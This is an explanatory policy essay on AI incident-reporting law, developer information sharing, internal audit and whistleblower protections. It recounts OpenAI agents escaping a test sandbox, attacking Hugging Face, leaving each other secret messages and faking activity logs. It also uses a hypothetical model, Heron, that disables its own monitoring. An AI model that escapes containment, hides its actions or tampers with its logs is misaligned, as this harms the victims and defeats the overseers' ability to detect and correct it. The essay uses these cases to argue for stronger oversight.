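Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incidents", which developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The act's Code of Practice sets precise deadlines, and developers can sign it to show that they comply.

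| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
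| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, but reports there go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Some of the state laws may not survive. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that the New York and California laws could be prime targets of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI regulation.

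New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a developer that investigates slowly may have longer to report it.

An American report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU code requires developers to report the chain of events, the model's role, the harm and their response, and eventually an analysis of the root cause. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

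Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California and New York summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

### What developers may leave out

Both states let developers redact their published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California gives no similar right to redact an incident report to the state, but developers have little need for one because they can write a short and plain statement that omits almost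 everything an engineer would want to know.

Under the EU code, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and its report on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. An American developer could therefore withhold what cleared evaluators had told it about its model's nuclear knowledge if US law required it to.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. Suppose the hypothetical model Heron disables its monitoring on a navy's secret network, and the navy's contract forbids the developer from telling anyone outside the federal government. The developer would probably not have to report the incident to California, however serious it was.

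California and New York may both accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of reports made under their own laws. New York would still get copies at the same time as the federal authorities. California's SB 53 doesn't require copies, so the state could have to rely on the federal authorities to pass the reports on.

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when only the Californian and European rules were in force. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. The table is drawn up as if OpenAI had linked its models to the breach on 20 July and all four laws had already applied.

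| Law | Who would receive a report | By | Would the law require one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | No, according to the state |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | 23 July | The definition is the same, so probably not unless officials read it more broadly |
| Illinois | Emergency agency and attorney general | 23 July | As in New York |
| EU act and code | AI Office | 25 July | Arguable. The code's 5-day deadline covers cyberattacks, but the act's definition requires serious harm, and one of the models was unreleased |

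At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said this was because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to deception that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

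Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it fell far short of showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The state could now reasonably argue that the fourth category applied, but its officials have given no sign of doing so.

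Under these laws, a regulator gets the details of an incident only if the incident shows deception or greater risk, but it often can't tell whether the incident does so without those details. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced dangerous abilities or a security failure, with brief reports for most events and fuller ones for the worst. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now favours a stronger law.

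California's attorney general had to use other powers. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered the subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

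OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Many of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. But 80 short reports would not have overwhelmed a state office, which could have learned from them that the July attack was not an isolated failure.

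### What protects a report once it is filed

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. Officials in both states can still pass reports to other parts of government, though California officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

A report that reaches a federal agency, or a test result that a developer gives CAISI, falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records. The act's fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, when the government had compelled a company to supply information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food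 Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The ruling did not decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is essential, so a developer should get one in writing. The ruling makes it much easier for an agency to withhold safety results, because the developer no longer has to show how a competitor would use them. A 2016 amendment still limits withholding by generally requiring the agency to foresee harm from disclosure, though courts have disagreed about what this means for commercial information.

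The exemption lets an agency withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act requires it to, by making it a crime for federal officials to reveal companies' trade secrets and similar business information unless the law authorises them to. The penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a company can't sue under the act, but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

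These penalties could also discourage useful warnings. Suppose CAISI learned from Heron's developer that criminals were dividing attacks among many accounts. An official who wanted to alert a rival developer would have to decide whether the method counted as confidential information from Heron's developer. As with over-classification, the official could be penalized for sharing too much but not for withholding the warning. Heron's developer could prevent this problem by agreeing in advance that CAISI may share the type of method without naming Heron.

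Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78(5) also lets them share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to learn about incidents that American law doesn't require anyone to report. The EU's separate law on access to documents also protects commercial interests but, unlike the American exemption, makes an exception for an overriding public interest in disclosure.

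### The agreement between developers

Regulators can order a repair, but another developer may be able to use a warning sooner. Suppose the gang that used Heron against hospitals spreads 40 accounts evenly over four developers' services. Each developer's filter looks for groups of 20 linked accounts, so it misses the ten on that developer's service. If the developers compared payment details and internet addresses, they would find all 40 without having to reveal how their models work.

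In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share this kind of information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as ways round a safeguard), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum did not publish the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell whether members have to share anything, or how quickly.

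The best-known example is from April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to detect Chinese companies that trained models on the answers of American models. This copying can strip out safeguards, so it affects safety, but it also costs all three companies money. Their cooperation against it is therefore weaker evidence that a developer would report a failure that embarrassed only itself.

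Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts by their own agents within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web. Both belong to the forum, but the timing suggests that they were responding to OpenAI's public announcement rather than to a warning shared through the forum. Members may have exchanged warnings privately before then.

### Antitrust law and the 2015 shield

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a technical warning is usually lawful, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal risk grows when companies discuss prices, customers or future products. Heron's developer would take little risk by telling a rival how a safeguard fails, but if the two agreed to delay their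 next models until both had a fix, that agreement may be illegal even if the delay would make people safer.

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk if a neutral body collects the warnings, the warnings leave out launch dates and commercial plans, and each developer decides separately how to respond to each one. According to Bloomberg, uncertainty about antitrust rules was still limiting what the three developers shared in April.

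The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection to companies that share cyber threat indicators. If a company follows the act, it is immune from lawsuits over the sharing, and the sharing is exempt from antitrust law. Indicators it gives the federal government are also exempt from freedom of information requests. The company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

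The act covers only some AI safety findings. Stolen credentials, the accounts behind an intrusion and a hacked server holding model weights would fit its definitions well. A prompt that gets Heron to write attack code might not, because the act protects controls that keep a computer system and its data secure, whereas Heron's safeguard protects other people's systems. A prompt that gets Heron to help with a biological weapon almost certainly falls outside the act.

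Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress restored it that November and extended it again early in 2026, but only to 30 September 2026. Indicators that companies shared while the act was in force keep their protection. Before sharing any after September 2026, a developer needs to confirm that Congress has renewed the act again.

Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that participation in the department's automated exchange for cyber-threat indicators fell from 304 members in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent. Much of that drop came from one large contributor leaving. Banks have kept their own sharing centre going since 1999, probably because members get warnings they can use the same day.

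### The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409

Section 2 of the order, published in the Federal Register, required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, by 2 July 2026. The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI developers and critical infrastructure companies. The clearinghouse is meant to check the software flaws that participants find, decide which repairs should go out first, and keep participants from duplicating each other's searches.

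This is needed because a model that can find many flaws will produce more reports than software makers can handle. But like the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, it covers only flaws in conventional software, so Heron's developer would have to report the bypass of its safeguard to the forum or directly to its rivals.

The order also leaves participants to rely on existing law for protection, because a president can't grant an antitrust exemption by executive order. Nor does the order bar the NSA from exploiting a reported flaw while the product's maker prepares a repair. The agency would give something up by promising in writing not to do so, but without that promise a cautious company might report the flaw only to the maker.

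### How aviation and nuclear power got people to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

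The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding a confidential reporting system for near-accidents. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and NASA has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, issues warnings and publishes reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received about two million reports.

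In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. In March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators had not learned of the Ohio case, and part of the reactor core melted. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a nuclear plant in the United States joined.

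INPO inspects each plant about every two years, grades it in confidence and circulates lessons from incidents. The grades carry weight because chief executives learn each other's at a private meeting and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Operators also knew that another meltdown anywhere could close every plant in the country. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO wasn't solely responsible for this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

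Pilots report because doing so protects them from punishment and NASA won't expose them. Nuclear operators report because their colleagues, insurer and regulator would all penalize them for staying silent. Neither reason currently applies as strongly to AI developers. In the complaint against OpenAI, the attorney general uses the company's admission of 80 incidents against it, which could discourage other developers from counting theirs. American power companies in 1979 were also mostly regional monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one may gain when another has to withdraw a model.

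The protection for pilots would be the easiest part to copy. A neutral body could collect reports of near-misses from developers, and regulators could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, as under the military safety privilege. As in civil aviation, the promise shouldn't cover serious harm.

### Whether confidential reports hide failures from the public

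A company that reports confidentially can meet its legal duty while its customers learn nothing. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in July, the public would have known that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, but not that the attackers were AI agents from a company whose products they used. Arnold and Llerena also argue that public discussion by outside experts, including staff at rival developers, greatly improved understanding of the attack.

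A private system can let a known problem continue. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting them to change. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO's private criticism worked much better once the NRC had made the failure public.

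But both industries also relied on public reports. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on air accidents, and nuclear operators must file public reports on significant events. The confidential systems add the near-misses and candid judgments that people would otherwise keep to themselves. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's private reports from a public interest group, partly so that INPO would keep supplying them. The public could already read the operators' own accounts of the same kinds of events.

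The objection is therefore strong against the current AI laws, which keep even the most serious incidents confidential, but weak against a confidential channel for near-misses. A better rule would require a short public notice of any incident that harmed an outsider, naming the developer, the type of failure and the harm. The rule could let the developer delay the notice until it had fixed the weakness, for example by up to 30 days, and require it to give the regulator a full account immediately. The Hugging Face incident would have required a notice, because the agents reached five customers' datasets.

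California and New York plan to publish only anonymised totals. Anonymity works for NASA because it receives about 100,000 reports a year, which makes any one pilot's hard to identify. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an anonymised account of an unusual incident would either identify the company or be too vague to learn from. California's emergency office must produce its first such report from 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, so the report may include very few incidents.

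## Passing warnings up and out of a company

A developer can't report an incident that its own managers don't know about. The employee who notices a problem may not have access to the records that would prove it, and the people who could act on it may not be allowed to hear what she knows.

### Why developers keep secrets from their own staff

Developers worry first about the theft of model weights and of training methods, which an engineer can memorize and take to a competitor. Some insiders may also be spies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

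Lawsuits are another reason, because a written warning that managers ignored is valuable evidence for anyone who sues the company. In its complaint over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. Lawyers who expect a claim like that may tell staff to report problems only to the legal department, where attorney–client privilege can keep the messages out of court. A safety researcher may then never learn that anyone reported the problem.

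These restrictions can leave out the people who are supposed to approve a model. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described how GPT-4 went into a test version of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

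Staff who take concerns directly to the board may be disciplined for it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, says HR gave him an official warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI has said it did not fire him for raising concerns.

### Standing access and escalated refusals

With standing access, safety staff can see certain records for every model, including unreleased ones, without asking. The records could include test results, incident logs and error rates for safeguards. Weights and training code can stay restricted, because few safety questions require copies of them. Case-by-case requests don't work when a researcher doesn't know a record exists, which was the 9/11 Commission's objection to need-to-know.

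Standing access increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking something or having an account hacked. Adding 20 safety staff would create about a 2 per cent chance of at least one leak a year, and adding 200 would raise that to about 18 per cent. That supports giving standing access to a small team, but not to everyone who is curious.

Some records will need tighter limits for a while, for example during an investigation of a suspected spy. A manager could withhold them from the safety team but would have to log an exception, stating the kind of record, the reason, who decided and when the restriction ends. The log would also make patterns visible. If one product team made 30 of the company's 40 exceptions in a quarter, somebody should ask why, even if each exception looked reasonable.

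Refusals should go automatically to someone who doesn't report to the manager who refused. For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, the rule might work like this:

1. On day 1, a safety researcher asks for the results of a test in which Heron switched off its own monitoring. The project manager refuses because the results mention an unannounced product, and logs the refusal.
2. By day 3, the heads of safety and security try to agree on a redacted version.
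3. If they can't, the company's chief auditor reads the full record by day 5.
4. By day 7, the auditor tells a committee of the board whether the record bears on Heron's release. The company can't release Heron until the committee has replied.

Without the hold on the release, the project manager could win by waiting.

The same rule could cover warnings that managers reject. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In that account, the employees had the evidence and reached people with the power to act, so wider access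 wouldn't have helped. Sending the disagreement to the board might not have changed the decision, but the directors would have known about the risk.

### An internal audit function

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies have long used them. The December 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adapts the idea to frontier developers. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. The paper describes this as dangerous when the records include model weights, so it recommends a different form of access for each type of information.

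| Type of information | Examples | Recommended access | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Ordinary company systems | Auditors can't plan properly or tell who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, test methods | Ordinary access under a non-disclosure agreement, with limits on handling documents | They can check what the policy promises but not whether the controls are well designed |
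| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Controlled access, with supervised reading of messages | They can't tell whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Weights, system logs, test results | A clean room, with limits on time and queries and a record of each session | They can say nothing reliable about the model and little about the systems around it |

A clean room is a computer environment with no outside network connection and no way to copy files or capture the screen. Only technical specialists would use it, while general auditors would read policies and personnel records on ordinary systems.

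If a developer won't allow technical access even on these terms, the paper recommends that the auditors offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The refusal would then have a visible consequence, because directors who expected a clean report would get one that describes what the auditors couldn't check.

The paper recommends a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The chief auditor can then keep the most sensitive records, while the specialists work from answers the chief auditor has checked. A wholly internal team keeps secrets safer but may not look independent, especially if its members helped design the controls they audit. A wholly external provider looks more independent, but the company has to share more with it.

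Speed is a problem because audits of high-risk areas are usually annual, while the paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A developer could therefore release three models between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and could fit between two releases, but it gives only limited assurance. Independence may be an even harder problem, since an auditor who reports to the board gains little independence if the founders control the board. The paper proposes a design and doesn't report a trial, so it can't show how often this would happen.

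### Lawful ways to take a trade secret outside

When internal channels fail, an employee can lawfully disclose some secrets to outsiders. The rules depend on the kind of secret, the recipient and sometimes the employee's job.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (United States) | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | American officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
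| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues on such work who can investigate or correct the problem |
| Whistleblower directive and AI Act (European Union) | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
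| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (United States, a bill) | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators and Congress |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them if they disclose the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that fails to do so can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

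The immunity has large gaps. It doesn't prevent the company from firing an employee, excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence, or help when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim at the outset because he hadn't yet established the facts needed for immunity. An employee takes less risk by first describing the documents to a lawyer and asking which ones she may copy.

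SB 53 protects staff from retaliation. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report quarterly to officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. An engineer who doesn't work on these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law but lets employers act against staff who breach trade secret confidentiality.

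European law is broader. From 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and a person who meets the directive's conditions may lawfully disclose a trade secret. She may go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, but an American employee who used it could still face a lawsuit at home, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity only for disclosures to American officials and lawyers.

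In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report serious dangers, even if those dangers break no law, and employers couldn't use contracts to remove the protection. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have passed it. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

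### Channels for classified information

None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to someone who isn't authorised to receive it. She can be prosecuted for doing so even if her warning is true. The usual authorised recipient is an inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency whose investigators have security clearances.

Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely.

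The procedure can stall. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, relying on legal advice, didn't forward it to the congressional intelligence committees by the deadline. The inspector general then told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it more than three weeks late.

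An urgent concern must also relate to intelligence activities, so a danger in a developer's commercial product may not qualify. US federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

### One employee with both kinds of evidence

Suppose a safeguards engineer at Heron's developer has a Secret clearance and helps run Heron on an intelligence agency's network. She has the company's design for a repaired filter and its error rates, which are trade secrets, and a Secret transcript of an attack in which the agency got past the filter using an undisclosed software flaw. Her manager has told the agency in writing that the filter passed every company test, which she knows is false. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, so she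 has a suspected violation of law to report.

| Recipient | Filter design and error rates | Secret transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The company's security officer, who is cleared and works on the project | Yes | Yes, in an approved room |
| A director without a clearance | Yes, through the company's reporting channel | No |
| Her lawyer, who has no clearance | Yes, in confidence | No |
| The California attorney general | Yes, in confidence | No |
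| The agency's inspector general | Yes, in confidence | Yes, by a secure route |
| The congressional intelligence committees | Probably, in confidence | Yes, if she follows the 1998 procedure |
| The EU's AI Office | Risky, because the American immunity doesn't apply | No |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Only what its agreement with the company allows | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

She should start with the inspector general, who can read both parts and compare the manager's letter with the transcript. She can also give the attorney general the company's error rates, but must not say that a classified test confirmed them, because even the test's existence may be secret. She could ask the inspector general's office to get approval for an unclassified sentence, much like a tear line, that she may repeat to her lawyer and the directors.

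If the transcript contained Restricted Data, even the security officer and the inspector general's staff would need authorisation for that category. If nobody had lied to the agency and her only complaint were that the filter was too weak, she might lose the trade secret immunity, because selling a weak filter isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53 would still protect her from retaliation for telling the attorney general, but only if she reasonably believed that the weakness created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

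### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have kept people quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

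The following month, current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which called for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Eleven signatories were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. That was fair, but they were complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and they could hardly have given many details without breaching those agreements.

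Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. According to CapEdge, Altman announced around that time that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the terms that let it cancel vested shares. This ended the financial threat, but former staff still had to protect the company's secrets.

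### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). His resignation post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger's reply suggests that at least one senior employee felt able to criticise Anthropic in public while working there.

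Weeks later David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that his essay for The Atlantic called for rigour like that of a nuclear plant and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

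Coxon and Robinson mostly gave their judgement of how their companies behave, which they could do without revealing trade secrets. Resigning works well for that kind of warning but badly for evidence about a particular model, because people who leave lose access to the records and still have to keep the company's secrets. Need-to-know restrictions don't seem to have been the problem in Robinson's case, since he wrote the safety reports and presumably saw more of the evidence than most of his colleagues.

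Staff can also issue broad warnings without leaving. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported on 1 October, is more relevant to sharing specific evidence. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its policies and the trust essential to its work. They deny leaking confidential information.

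They also say that the company gave them different reasons. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company told her it was for opening an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for its removal. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

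OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Staff could be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because those who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe.

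The evidence that might settle the dispute may no longer exist. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution against hackers, but they also erase evidence that could show a conversation was harmless. A written list of what Korbak could tell METR, and a company channel that kept copies of messages, would have protected both him and OpenAI.

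The law gives little protection to conversations like these. Neither SB 53 nor the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to METR or Redwood, so staff depend on whatever the company has agreed with the evaluator. SB 53 could help the three dismissed employees only if they showed that their warnings to managers or officials about a catastrophic danger had contributed to their dismissal.

An earlier case at OpenAI was just as hard for outsiders to judge. In February, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Before a developer dismisses a safety employee, a board committee or chief auditor could review the evidence and give the employee written reasons. This would delay some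 justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime.

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Read literally, that promise would be too broad, because safety information can include the design of a filter that an attacker wants to bypass. OpenAI could make a narrower promise that names the permitted recipients, as SB 53 does, and adds the evaluators to whom it has already given access.
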